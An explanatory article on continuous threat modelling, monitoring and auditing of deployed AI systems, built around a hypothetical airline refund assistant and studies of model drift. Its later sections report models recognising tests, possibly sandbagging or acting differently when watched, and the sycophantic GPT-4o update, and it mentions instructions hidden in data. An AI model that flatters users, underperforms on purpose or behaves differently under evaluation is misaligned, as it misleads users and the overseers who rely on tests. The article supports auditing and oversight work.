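# Continuous threat modelling and auditing of deployed AI systems

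## What are continuous threat modelling and continuous auditing?

Threat modelling means writing down what could go wrong with an artificial intelligence (AI) system and what should prevent it. Auditing means examining the system against a standard. Both are continuous when the people responsible keep revising the threat model and repeating the audit after release, for as long as the system is in use.

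Threat modelling comes from computer security and continuous auditing from accounting. Both are applied to AI because of a worry that testing before release is not enough. Companies now commonly test AI models before release, but the tests mostly take place in controlled settings, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026, NIST AI 800-4), a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A model can also give different outputs to the same input, and no test environment reproduces the variety of real use.

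### Four activities, one example

Suppose an airline puts an assistant on its website to answer questions about bookings and refunds. The airline pays an AI company for access to a language model, adds instructions and a copy of its fare rules, and connects a tool that can look up a booking and pay small refunds. The AI company is the provider, the organisation that develops a model and makes it available. The airline is the deployer, the organisation that uses a model in its own product or decisions. Rao and colleagues cite a similar real case among the failures of deployed systems, in which Air Canada was held liable for bad advice that its chatbot gave a passenger.

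Neither company sees the whole system. The airline cannot look inside the model, and the provider often does not know how its customers use it unless they track that use and report it.

Now take a single fault, the assistant promising a refund that the fare rules do not allow, and follow it through the four activities.

A threat model is a structured, written account of what a system must protect, what could go wrong, who or what could cause it, and which safeguards the organisation relies on. The airline's threat model would list its money and its passengers' trust as things to protect, and false refund promises as something that could go wrong. A fraudster might cause them on purpose, or an honest passenger by accident with an oddly worded question. The safeguards might be an instruction to answer only from the fare rules and a cap on how much the tool can pay. The airline can write all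 this down before anyone has seen the fault occur.

A stress test is a deliberate attempt to make the system fail under hard, unusual or hostile conditions. The airline's testers would send it made-up sad stories, fake quotations from the fare rules and messages that mix languages, then check whether any reply contains a promise. Testing in which people or programs play the attacker is usually called red teaming.

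Monitoring is the ongoing collection of data on a system in use. Here it would mean logging real passengers' conversations, refunds and complaints. The logs may show that refunds doubled in March, but not whether that is acceptable.

An algorithmic audit checks whether a system's behaviour or effects meet a stated standard and reports the result to someone who can act on it. Say the airline's standard is that at most 1 in 100 answers about refunds may contradict the fare rules. An auditor draws 400 refund answers from the logs, finds 9 wrong, and reports the failure to the head of customer service, who has the authority to switch the refund tool off.

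### The cycle

The activities inform one another. The airline's staff use the threat model to decide what to test and what to log. The auditor judges the findings from stress tests and monitoring against the standard, and someone then has to fix any faults.

Suppose that 7 of the 9 wrong answers date from the week after the airline changed its fare rules, when the assistant was still using the old copy. The airline replaces the copy and sets up a daily update. It also has to revise the threat model, which named fraudsters and confused passengers as causes but not the airline's own documents. It adds a cause (a change in the rules), a safeguard (the daily update), a stress test (questions about every rule that changed in the past month) and a quantity to log (the age of the copy). The next round of testing starts from the revised model. Threat modelling is continuous when the written account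 is revised in this way in response to findings, incidents and changes.

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) notes that an organisation has to correct a live system quickly, while people are using it, which rules out retraining the whole model. The process can also stall between finding a problem and fixing it. Practitioners at NIST's workshops said it was unclear what the plan was once monitoring had found an anomaly, and one asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" One participant also said that finance has refined threat models for spotting indicators of harm, while other sectors are still working towards them.

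### Three meanings of "continuous"

Another workshop participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The question is fair, because writers use the word for three different arrangements.

"Continuous" can mean always running. For example, a program checks every refund answer against the fare rules as the assistant gives it, and raises an alarm if they don't match. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) uses the word in this sense, describing continuous audit as automatic and ongoing, in contrast to audit at scheduled intervals. Such checks are fast, but they can catch only faults that a program can recognise.

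"Continuous" can mean repeated on a schedule, such as an audit of 400 answers every quarter. *AuditMAI* (2024), which proposes infrastructure for such audits, calls automatic *periodic* assessments continuous. A schedule leaves room for human judgement and keeps costs predictable, but a fault that appears the day after an audit can last until the next one.

"Continuous" can also mean repeated after a change, such as a new model version or new fare rules. This focuses effort where the risk has changed, but it depends on somebody noticing the change, which is hard for an airline if the provider alters the model without telling it.

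In the broad sense, continuous auditing means repeating audits automatically, on a schedule or whenever the system changes, instead of examining the system only once. These arrangements work well together, and how often to use each is a separate question.

### From ledgers to models

Continuous auditing began in accounting, where auditors traditionally examined the books in cycles, after the business had taken place. *Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence* (Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki, 2022) traces the practice to a 1989 paper by Groomer and Murthy on building audit modules into database applications. In 1991 Vasarhelyi and Halper added a monitoring layer for auditors. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants defined continuous auditing in 1999 as a method for independent auditors to give written assurance at the same time as the events concerned, or shortly afterwards.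 By 2018 Eulerich and Kalinichenko were describing an electronic system that audits defined objects against preset criteria and reports deviations to the auditor.

The range of material audited also widened. The first edition of the guide from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body, concentrated on transactions. The second edition, *Continuous Auditing*, also covered security levels, logs, incidents and unstructured data, which are much closer to the data an AI system produces.

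The GRC Report commentary *The Idea of Continuous Assurance* objects that testing every transaction is still auditing the past, since it examines the data and not the controls meant to keep future data right. Likewise, a program that checks every refund answer from the airline's assistant shows only how the assistant has behaved so far. The threat model and the stress tests have to address whether the safeguards would stop a new kind of fraud.

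When Minkkinen and colleagues looked for work applying this tradition to AI, they found general calls to monitor algorithms but no established literature on continuous auditing of AI. They therefore defined it as a "(nearly) real-time electronic support system for auditors" that continuously and automatically checks whether an AI system is consistent with the relevant norms and standards. This definition is narrower than the broad sense above because it covers only the technical system and excludes a team that repeats an audit by hand each quarter.

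They then scored more than thirty published tools and frameworks for auditing AI, with one point for each of six criteria:

- it works in real time or nearly so
- it repeats regularly
- it collects and evaluates data
- it runs automatically
- it applies criteria set in advance
- it serves a legal requirement

Few tools scored high. The most common features were data collection, automation and preset criteria, which one-off audits also have. Regular repetition was the rarest, although it is central to continuous auditing. The search was targeted, not systematic, and the scores reflect what each publication describes, so a tool with a low score might still be suitable for weekly use. Auditors also could not simply reuse the accounting systems, because those follow purchase orders and invoices, whereas an AI audit has to judge behaviour against norms. Two years later, *AuditMAI* still reported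 a lack of clear standards, requirements and technical tools.

Automated auditors need auditing too. If the airline uses a second language model to grade the first, the grader may be just as opaque, and a third model to check the grader would itself need checking. Minkkinen and colleagues suggest keeping audit systems simple and transparent, certifying them, and borrowing the "three lines of defence" from corporate risk control, in which operational managers, a risk function and internal auditors each check in turn. They expect continuous auditing to suit internal auditors best, since it needs constant access to the system.

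*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* says continuous auditing can help companies that build the most advanced models find problems earlier and make fewer requests to staff for logs and walkthroughs. It weighs these benefits against the cost of building and maintaining the infrastructure, the need for skills that internal audit teams often lack, and the security risk of accumulating sensitive data. It recommends continuous auditing mainly for system-level controls and some technical signals, where assurance quickly becomes outdated.

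### NIST's map of monitoring

Rao and colleagues surveyed the neighbouring field of monitoring. They drafted a set of categories from 23 papers, with some help from three language models. In April and May 2025 they held three online workshops: one for 33 experts from federal agencies, one for 26 outside experts and one for 157 members of a NIST consortium. (That makes 216 people, though they put the total at over 250.) The collection grew to 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the participants' statements and excerpts from the papers by theme. This produced six categories of monitoring, shown here with examples from the airline's assistant.

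| Category | What it measures | In the airline's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of refund answers that match the fare rules |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives steady service | Response times; failed calls to the booking tool |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Passengers who give up and telephone instead |
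| Security | Where the system is open to attack and misuse | Attempts to extract another passenger's booking |
| Compliance | Whether the system keeps to laws, standards and guidelines | Handling of passengers' personal data |
| Large-scale impacts | Properties with wide effects downstream | Whether some groups of passengers fare worse across all routes |

Compared with the literature, workshop participants talked more about human factors and less about security. Rao and colleagues think human factors may be under-explored.

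Five groups of obstacles affect all six categories. The first is a lack of trusted methods and tools. There are no agreed standards, results vary from run to run, measures that suit one use do not suit another, and monitoring can itself invade privacy. The second is poor visibility, for the reason already given about providers and deployers. The third is the pace of change, because vendors add features faster than customers can work out how to monitor them, and human reviewers cannot keep up with the volume. The fourth is weak incentives, as competition rewards speed and companies gain little by reporting incidents. The fifth is limited resources, since monitoring takes money, computing power and qualified staff.

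Other obstacles each affect one category of monitoring. Functionality monitoring needs correct answers to compare outputs with, and often nobody has them. The airline can consult its fare rules, but a company whose assistant gives open-ended advice may have no such reference. Logs are scattered across different machines. Passengers ignore pop-up surveys unless they are angry. Some models may behave better when they detect monitoring. Once a provider has published a model's trained parameters for anyone to download, it can't track their use or recall them.

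This catalogue lists obstacles that practitioners and authors report, based partly on near-verbatim notes of unrecorded meetings. It does not measure how often each obstacle stops an organisation from monitoring.

### Is monitoring a kind of auditing?

Participants also asked how monitoring differs from an audit, and Rao and colleagues list the question as open. It is hard to answer partly because their definition of monitoring covers "any type of measurement", including evaluation.

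Accountants tend to distinguish continuous auditing from continuous monitoring by who runs the check. KPMG's *Continuous Auditing and Monitoring* describes both as automated feedback mechanisms, which count as auditing when internal auditors use them and as monitoring when management does. On this view, the airline's daily comparison of answers with fare rules would become monitoring if the auditors handed it to the customer-service team. Such handovers are normal practice, and *Defining Targets for Continuous IT Auditing Using COBIT 2019*, from the information-systems auditors' association ISACA, recommends that auditors pass on the controls they have built and develop new measures. According to the IIA's *Continuous Auditing and Monitoring* (2025), the auditors add assurance for the board and senior management.

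That works inside a company but applies little to regulators or outside researchers. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) define an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based assessment, typically of compliance with standards set beforehand. A dashboard that the customer-service team watches would not meet this definition because the team isn't independent. Even if someone independent watched it, it would not be an audit without a stated standard.

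Vadlamani and colleagues, by contrast, nearly merge the two. They treat auditing as the statistical monitoring of constraints, in which the auditor keeps estimating the risk that the system violates a requirement and intervenes when that risk passes a threshold. They also turn NIST's six monitoring categories into six kinds of audit. This approach suits systems whose behaviour varies, but it requires a precisely written constraint, and they concede that no such specification exists yet for safety.

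Their own example shows how much depends on that step. COMPAS is a tool used in US criminal justice to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. The news organisation ProPublica found it unfair to Black defendants because it produced false alarms about them more often. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated across groups, which is a different test of fairness. Both sides relied on the same data, so more monitoring could not have settled the dispute. This is a good reason to use "monitoring" for supplying evidence and "auditing" for judging it against a standard that someone has chosen and can defend.

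*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a division of labour that fits this separation. Auditors certify a system within certain parameters, and automated monitoring of its fastest-changing parts raises an alert when the system leaves them. For the airline, an alert would mean that the last audit may no longer describe the current assistant. The proposal still needs agreement on which changes are large enough to matter, which the paper says the field has not yet reached.

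## Why does an assessment made before release stop being reliable?

A result from before release can mislead because the system has changed since the test, even if the result was right at the time. It can also mislead because the test never resembled real use, so the result was wrong from the start.

What to do next depends on whether the model has changed or the original test didn't reflect real use. Suppose the airline's testers found before launch that 1 refund answer in 200 contradicted the fare rules, but among real passengers the figure is 1 in 40. If the provider has changed the model since the test, running the same test again will show the new figure. If the testers sent only tidy questions in English, while passengers write half-sentences in several languages, repeating the test will still give 1 in 200, so they need a different test.

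### Same name, different behaviour

The airline's software requests its model by name, and the provider decides what that name delivers. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) distinguishes two ways this can mislead an auditor. Version drift is a change in how a provider serves a model, such as a new safety filter or different default settings, while the model and its name stay the same. Product drift is the replacement, redirection or retirement of the model behind a name. Both happen without any action by the airline, and the model's replies may not reveal the change.

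In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models then used in ChatGPT. GPT-4's performance changed greatly on several tasks, improving on some and declining on others.

| GPT-4's task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Says correctly whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
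| Answers medical licensing questions correctly | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Answers opinion-survey questions at all | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Answers sensitive questions it should decline | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Writes code that runs exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Answers multi-step questions through a search tool | 1.2% | 37.8% |

A language model's answers vary from run to run, so part of any difference between versions is chance. To measure this variation, Chen and colleagues ran the opinion survey twice on each version of GPT-3.5. Answers differed between runs on 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, but they differed between the two versions on 27%. Averages can also hide changes. GPT-4's score on the medical exam fell by about 4 points, but 12.2% of its answers changed, because the June version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones.

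Some headlines took the paper to mean that ChatGPT was getting stupider. A commentary, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that the paper had found a change in behaviour but no loss of capability. A model gains its capabilities in pre-training, which is so expensive that providers never repeat it for the same model. They do regularly repeat fine-tuning, the cheaper training that follows, which shapes whether and how the model uses those capabilities. The first version of the paper had also tested only prime numbers. When the commentators tried 500 composite numbers, the March GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June one almost always guessed "composite", so neither seemed to be working out the answer.

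The figures in the table come from a later version of the paper, which tested as many composites as primes. The June GPT-4 called 98.7% of those numbers composite, which is consistent with the commentary. The March version still got 84% right, but many of the added composites were easy ones, such as even numbers, which the commentators had left out, so it is doubtful whether GPT-4 lost any real skill at arithmetic. The programming result is clearer. The June version wrapped its code in formatting marks that stopped it from running. Once Chen and colleagues removed them, the share of correct programs rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. Zou himself said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to tell in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

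The objection is right, but as the commentators acknowledge, it gives a deployer little comfort. Software that ran GPT-4's code as delivered would have broken in June, even though the code itself had improved. With the search tool, the March version had the formatting problem. In one case it found the right answer but wrote it in a form that the surrounding software could not read. An audit describes how a model behaves in a particular set-up, and a small change of format can overturn the result.

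OpenAI offered the March and June versions under separate dated names, so developers could stay on either one for a few months before having to move. Undated names give developers less protection. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT responds to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. In October 2025 they ran 14 conversations with "gpt-5-chat-latest" through an application programming interface (API), which programs use to send requests to a model. They compared the results with those that SpiralBench, an existing benchmark, had obtained under the same name in August. In August harmful behaviours, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, outweighed helpful ones, such as pushing back, by about ten to one. In October helpful behaviours outweighed harmful ones by a similar ratio.

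The sample is small, and two different teams ran the tests. But an older model, GPT-4o, scored about the same both times, so a difference in method is an unlikely explanation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that the provider can point a model name of this kind to an updated version, so product drift is a plausible cause.

### Three audits of the same investor

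Facchini studied how such changes affect an audit result that somebody already relies on. A language model played a venture capital investor. It received a start-up pitch and a founder profile, and replied whether to invest and how many euros. The pitch stayed the same while the founder varied. Names signalled gender and one of six origins. The university was either elite (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or a less prestigious one in the same country (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). Each model judged each of the 216 resulting founder profiles 25 times.

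Facchini ran the audit on 14 September 2025 with four models, on 14 September 2026 with six, and on 18 and 19 October 2026 with six models and six different pitches. The three waves totalled 248,400 calls over 13 months. Every model favoured founders from elite universities on the original pitch. Facchini does not call this unfair, since education is not a protected attribute and an investor might defend the preference. Facchini uses the measured preference as an example of the kind of figure that an auditor certifies and a regulator accepts.

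The study reports each effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual values spread. In September 2025, GPT-4.1 gave elite founders an average of €16,950 more than other founders. The standard deviation was about €36,000, so d was 0.47. By convention, 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. If the amounts followed bell curves, a randomly chosen elite founder would receive more than a randomly chosen other founder about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

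Of the four models from 2025, only GPT-4.1 was still available under its old name a year later. The name included a date, which is supposed to fix the version, and the prompts in the two waves were identical. Yet the elite-education effect shrank from 0.47 to 0.37, and the advantage for French names over white American ones fell from 0.30 to 0.00. The penalties for having studied in China or Britain rather than the United States shrank by 60% and 79% respectively.

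Facchini measured nine effects, and a joint test of whether they differed between the two years gave p = 0.005. If nothing had changed, differences this large would turn up by chance about once in 200 such comparisons.

No single effect remained statistically significant after the strictest correction. A strict correction is appropriate because the 5,400 answers in each wave involve only 36 names, so they are not all independent, and because testing nine effects gives nine chances of a false positive. After allowing for both, the p-value was 0.585 for the elite effect and 0.131 for the French effect, well above the usual limit of 0.05. The evidence therefore supports a change in the overall pattern but doesn't establish which effect changed.

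The October repeat shows roughly how much GPT-4.1 varies over a short time. The elite effect was 0.38 in October, almost the same as in September. For four of the nine effects, including the elite and French ones, the change over the year was at least four times the change over five weeks. For the effects of gender and of Latinx and Kurdish names, the two changes were closer in size, so the changes over the year may be ordinary variation.

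The cause is unknown. Facchini could not tell from the answers alone whether OpenAI had changed how it served GPT-4.1 or had switched to another model under the same name without announcing it. OpenAI's documentation says that its infrastructure changes a few times a year and that this can alter outputs, but no document shows that such a change happened between the two waves.

The providers had retired two of the other models, and the host of the third had withdrawn it from the service Facchini used. An investment fund in that position would have to switch, probably to the successor its provider offers. Facchini compared all four originals with their successors, and the overall pattern of effects differed in every pair.

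DeepSeek's old model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than other founders and, among those it funded, gave them €30,435 more. Its successor funded elite founders 33 points more often and gave them €9,403 more. An auditor who looked only at the amounts given to funded founders would have reported an improvement and missed the wider gap in funding rates.

The effect size d can rise even when the gap in euros shrinks. For Mistral's pair, d more than doubled, from 0.23 to 0.51, while the gap fell from €24,084 to €19,691. This happened because d is the gap divided by the standard deviation, which dropped from €106,000 to €39,000.

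For Google, DeepSeek and Mistral, Facchini compared a model measured in 2025 with a successor measured in 2026, so the effect of changing the model cannot be separated from the effect of the time between measurements. Only OpenAI's models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were run on the same day. Their overall patterns differed clearly (p < 0.001). The elite gap was larger for GPT-5.6 Sol (€24,987) than for GPT-4.1 (€12,966), but this difference was not statistically significant after correction.

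A fund could plan a new audit if it had enough notice that its model was about to change. Facchini read the public documentation and contracts of the five model providers and of Together AI, the platform that hosted DeepSeek.

| Provider or host | Stated notice for standard models | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months' notice for GPT-4.1, which closes in January 2027 |
| Google | None | 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash; requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash go to 3.8 Flash from 8 October 2026 |
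| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks; 3 days for a redirection | Withdrew DeepSeek-V3.1 on 14 May 2026; date of notice unknown |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1 still in service |

In the two cases where Facchini could compare stated notice with actual notice, OpenAI and Mistral each gave half of what they had stated. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason. None of the contracts guarantees a stable model, and the notice periods appear in documentation that the provider can edit. All the stated periods are shorter than the year for which New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool. Google announced its redirection in a changelog, so a customer who looked only at the model's replies would have missed it.

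The study is a preprint by one author, who formed the theory and three of the four hypotheses after collecting the first two waves. Those waves are consistent with the theory but cannot test it. In 2025 the software did not record which model had answered, and OpenAI's usage history no longer goes back that far, so the evidence that GPT-4.1 answered is the code Facchini ran at the time.

One repeat per model is also too few to show how much a model's results normally vary. The elite effect of Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, and Facchini cannot say whether that was a real change. Nobody checked whether the names suggest the intended origins, and only one person classified the provider documents, with help from a language model. Facchini also states that a language model drafted substantial parts of the text.

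### What an old result is still worth

A sceptic could argue from the same data that audit findings carry over to later models. The preference for elite universities appeared in all sixteen runs of the original pitch, across five providers and 13 months. It also appeared in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch in October 2026, and the three exceptions all came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who had read only the September 2025 audit would have been right to expect the preference in the successor models.

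Other studies have also found little change. Chen and colleagues cite a project called ChatLog, which found that ChatGPT's results on common benchmarks mostly shifted by less than 5%. Facchini cites research in which an early and a late version of GPT-3.5 responded similarly to 18 biases known to affect managers' decisions.

Facchini's theory of evidence anchoring is meant to explain both the persistence and the change. It sorts audit evidence by who controls changes to the model and by whether the audited property belongs to one model or to a whole class of models that learned from similar data. A bias that belongs to the whole class can persist while the figures for any one model go out of date. If the fund runs a model on its own machines, it decides when the model changes, so it knows when its audit has lapsed. If a provider runs the model, the provider's decisions determine the audit's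 temporal validity, the period during which the result still describes the system in use. The fund may not notice when that period ends. Facchini studied only class-wide properties of models that a provider controls, so the rest of the theory is untested.

This evidence suggests that an old audit predicts the direction of a bias fairly well but its size poorly. If an audit found a bias in one model, that is a good reason to look for the same bias in its successor. A finding that the bias stayed below some limit is much less useful, because it depends on the size. The size varied with the pitch even within one model tested on the same two days. For every model except GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest elite effect across pitches was between 1.6 and 2.7 times the smallest.

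The study also does not show that most properties persist. Facchini chose to test elite education because its effect was large and present in every model, and effects like that are the most likely to survive a change of model. The advantage for French names was also clear in 2025, at 0.30, but an auditor who expected it to last would probably have been wrong.

### Changes around an unchanged model

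A result can also go out of date even if the model does not change. Vadlamani and colleagues list several reasons why testing before release cannot predict behaviour in use, including shifting data, users who adapt, and connections to other software.

Distribution shift occurs when the cases a system handles differ from those its makers used to build or test it. Suppose the airline's assistant gets 0.5% of routine refund questions wrong and 8% of questions about flights cancelled by a strike. If strike questions make up 5% of the test, the overall error rate is 0.875%, within the airline's limit of 1 in 100. If a strike then raises their share to 40%, the overall error rate rises to 3.5%, although the assistant answers each kind of question as accurately as before. An auditor who had recorded the two error rates separately could have predicted this rise, but only for kinds of question that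 someone had thought to include in the test.

Users also adapt to the system. Passengers may learn from one another that mentioning a funeral gets a quicker refund, and soon many more messages mention funerals. Attackers adapt deliberately. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released in 2016, which users goaded into posting offensive messages. Feedback can also develop between a system and its users. If the assistant looks up earlier cases to decide new ones, each refund it wrongly pays becomes a precedent for later cases.

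New tools and permissions change how much harm a mistake can do. When the assistant can only write text, a false promise of a refund leads to an argument. Once it can issue the refund, the same mistake loses money, and if it can also cancel bookings, a misunderstanding may leave a passenger without a seat. Even if the model makes mistakes no more often than before, the assessment covered a less powerful system.

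Connecting a model to other software also adds sources of failure that a test of the model alone will miss. In one case, GPT-4 gave a correct answer, but it was lost because the search tool could not read it. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that results become more variable as evaluators move from a single model to a whole system, and then to several AI agents working together.

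### Tests that never resembled real use

Evaluators usually test chatbots through the API, because it lets a program send thousands of questions cheaply. Most people use the chat window, where the provider may add filters, its own instructions and a memory of earlier conversations. Kirgis and colleagues compared the two by having another language model play a troubled user in 56 conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5, half through the API and half in the chat window. Each conversation lasted 20 turns, and two research assistants graded the replies.

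GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat window, where it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 differed less between the two and behaved somewhat worse in the chat window. According to OpenAI's documentation, the API versions exist so that people can evaluate the chat models. The sample is small and the two graders agreed only moderately, but because the difference ran in opposite directions for the two models, testers cannot correct their API results by a fixed amount.

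In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that had passed its checks but proved markedly sycophantic in use. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

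Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small group of users given the new version with those of other users, and the group seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable results and launched.

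The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. People tend to enjoy flattery, so a test of whether they like a model will favour one that flatters them. OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, adds that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and spent two days watching early use, internal signals and user feedback. The problem was clear by Sunday, and late that night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had not announced the update beforehand, because it expected the change to be subtle.

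OpenAI wrote these accounts of its own mistake, and they include no figures for how sycophantic the model became. They do show that monitoring after release found within days a problem that the checks before release had missed. More tests of the same kinds would probably not have helped, because the existing ones didn't measure sycophancy. OpenAI has since said that it will add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release.

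Lack of time can narrow the tests further. NPR reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that assesses models' biological capabilities, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release and reduced the scope of its work. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

### Models that recognise a test

Even a realistic test may mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested. The model might then behave better than usual because it appears to be under examination, or worse because actions in a simulation have no consequences. It might also deliberately underperform on a test of a dangerous skill. Testers who suspect that the model recognised the test therefore do not know which way to correct the result.

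Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use in *EvalDetectBench*. They gathered 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model read the transcripts and answered up to five questions about each one, such as whether the exchange seemed to have arisen naturally. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

Li and colleagues summarise the results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test scores higher than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The models reached between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best.

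These scores measure an ability that models show when asked. They are not evidence that a model considers, unprompted, whether it is being tested during a test, or that it acts on its conclusion. The scores also depend on which model wrote the transcript. All the models that Li and colleagues checked for this judged transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be more like real use than those from other models, and the identity of the writing model explained 11.25% of the variation in scores for real conversations.

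Models sometimes remark, unprompted, that they may be in a test. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the report that a provider publishes with a new model), in which the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. A model that makes no such remark may still register that it is in a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applied simple classifiers to the internal activity of six models, and the classifiers could separate test prompts from real-use prompts in all six, with an AUROC above 0.7. The paper also cites a 2026 Anthropic document in which an outside evaluator declined to assess an advanced model's alignment, because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

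*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews conflicting findings on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Abdelnabi and Salem altered models' internal activity to strengthen or weaken their awareness of a test. Safety-relevant behaviour changed, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. Schoen and colleagues added or removed remarks about testing in a model's written reasoning and found that the rate of covert actions changed. Knecht and colleagues made the same kind of change to the reasoning of models with publicly available parameters and found at most small effects on the answers. The size of the problem probably depends on the model and the behaviour, so a result for one model is weak evidence about another.

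Practitioners disagree about how worried to be. NPR quotes an open statement in which Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, warns that developers are losing the ability to evaluate how models behave when the models believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, tells NPR there is fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks to pursue long-term goals. Both can be right, because Mallen is describing what evaluators have found so far, while Selsam is warning that their method is getting weaker.

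An auditor can avoid part of the problem of models recognising tests by judging real conversations, as the airline's auditor did with 400 refund answers from the logs. This works for common behaviour, but a sample of that size will hardly ever include a dangerous action that occurs once in a million conversations. To study such an action, the auditor still has to provoke it in a test.

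## How is a threat model kept up to date?

A threat model goes out of date for the same reasons a test result does, and testers who rely on an old one will look for problems in the wrong places. Updating it is manageable if the first version lists the parts of the system, the threats and the assumptions separately, because a change usually affects only some entries.

### Writing the first version

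Practitioners often build a threat model around four questions popularised by the security engineer Adam Shostack: what are we building, what can go wrong, what will we do about it, and did we do well enough?

The airline's staff answer "what are we building" by drawing a data flow diagram, which shows the parts of the system and the information that moves between them. A passenger's message goes to the airline's software, which adds the standing instructions, the relevant fare rules and the passenger's booking, and sends all of it to the provider's model. The model returns either an answer for the passenger or a request to the refund tool. The staff then mark the trust boundaries, the points where information passes between people or programs that the airline trusts to different degrees. One boundary lies between the passenger and the airline's software, and another between that software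 and the provider.

In its guidance on threat modelling for AI, Microsoft advises teams to describe the system as it operates, not as a simplified design document shows it. The step that assembles the text for the model needs particular care, because a language model receives instructions and data in a single stream, whereas ordinary software treats what a user types as data. A sentence in a passenger's message, or in a document the assistant looks up, can therefore act as an instruction.

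The staff also list the assets the airline wants to protect. Money and personal data are easy to name. Microsoft warns that teams often under-protect abstract assets such as trust and correctness, although failures to protect these do the most lasting damage.

The last part of the description is a list of assumptions, the things that must be true for the safeguards to work. The airline might write down these four:

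- the assistant sees only the booking of the passenger who has logged in
- each conversation starts afresh
- only the passenger in the conversation sees the reply
- the provider will announce any change of model

Some assumptions concern parts that the airline cannot inspect. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) notes that developers often build on other companies' datasets and trained models and have no settled way to judge the risks they inherit. It recommends that the team state and justify a security assumption about each such component, even if the supplier reveals nothing about how it works.

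The question "what can go wrong" covers both attacks and accidents, and several published catalogues help answer it. To decide "what will we do about it", organisations have traditionally multiplied each threat's impact by its likelihood and dealt with the highest scores first. Microsoft argues that this stops working at large scale. A failure that occurs once in a million conversations would happen about once every 50 days at an airline with 20,000 conversations a day, but 2,000 times a day at a service with two billion. Microsoft therefore prioritises threats by impact and uses likelihood to choose the response. A rare but severe failure might go to a human reviewer, while a frequent one needs an automatic control. Teams need some discipline in using this approach because they can always think of another severe failure.

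Staff answer the question "did we do well enough?" by testing each safeguard and recording the remaining risk. Microsoft expects some risk to remain in any system whose output varies. It concentrates on limiting the damage when the model misinterprets its input, and on keeping logs so that staff can trace a bad action to its cause.

### What the catalogues cover

STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat that Microsoft developed for ordinary software, takes its name from their initials. In the airline's case they might look like this:

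- Spoofing: a fraudster poses as another passenger.
- Tampering: someone alters the copy of the fare rules.
- Repudiation: a passenger denies having accepted a voucher, and no log can settle the matter.
- Information disclosure: the assistant reveals another passenger's booking.
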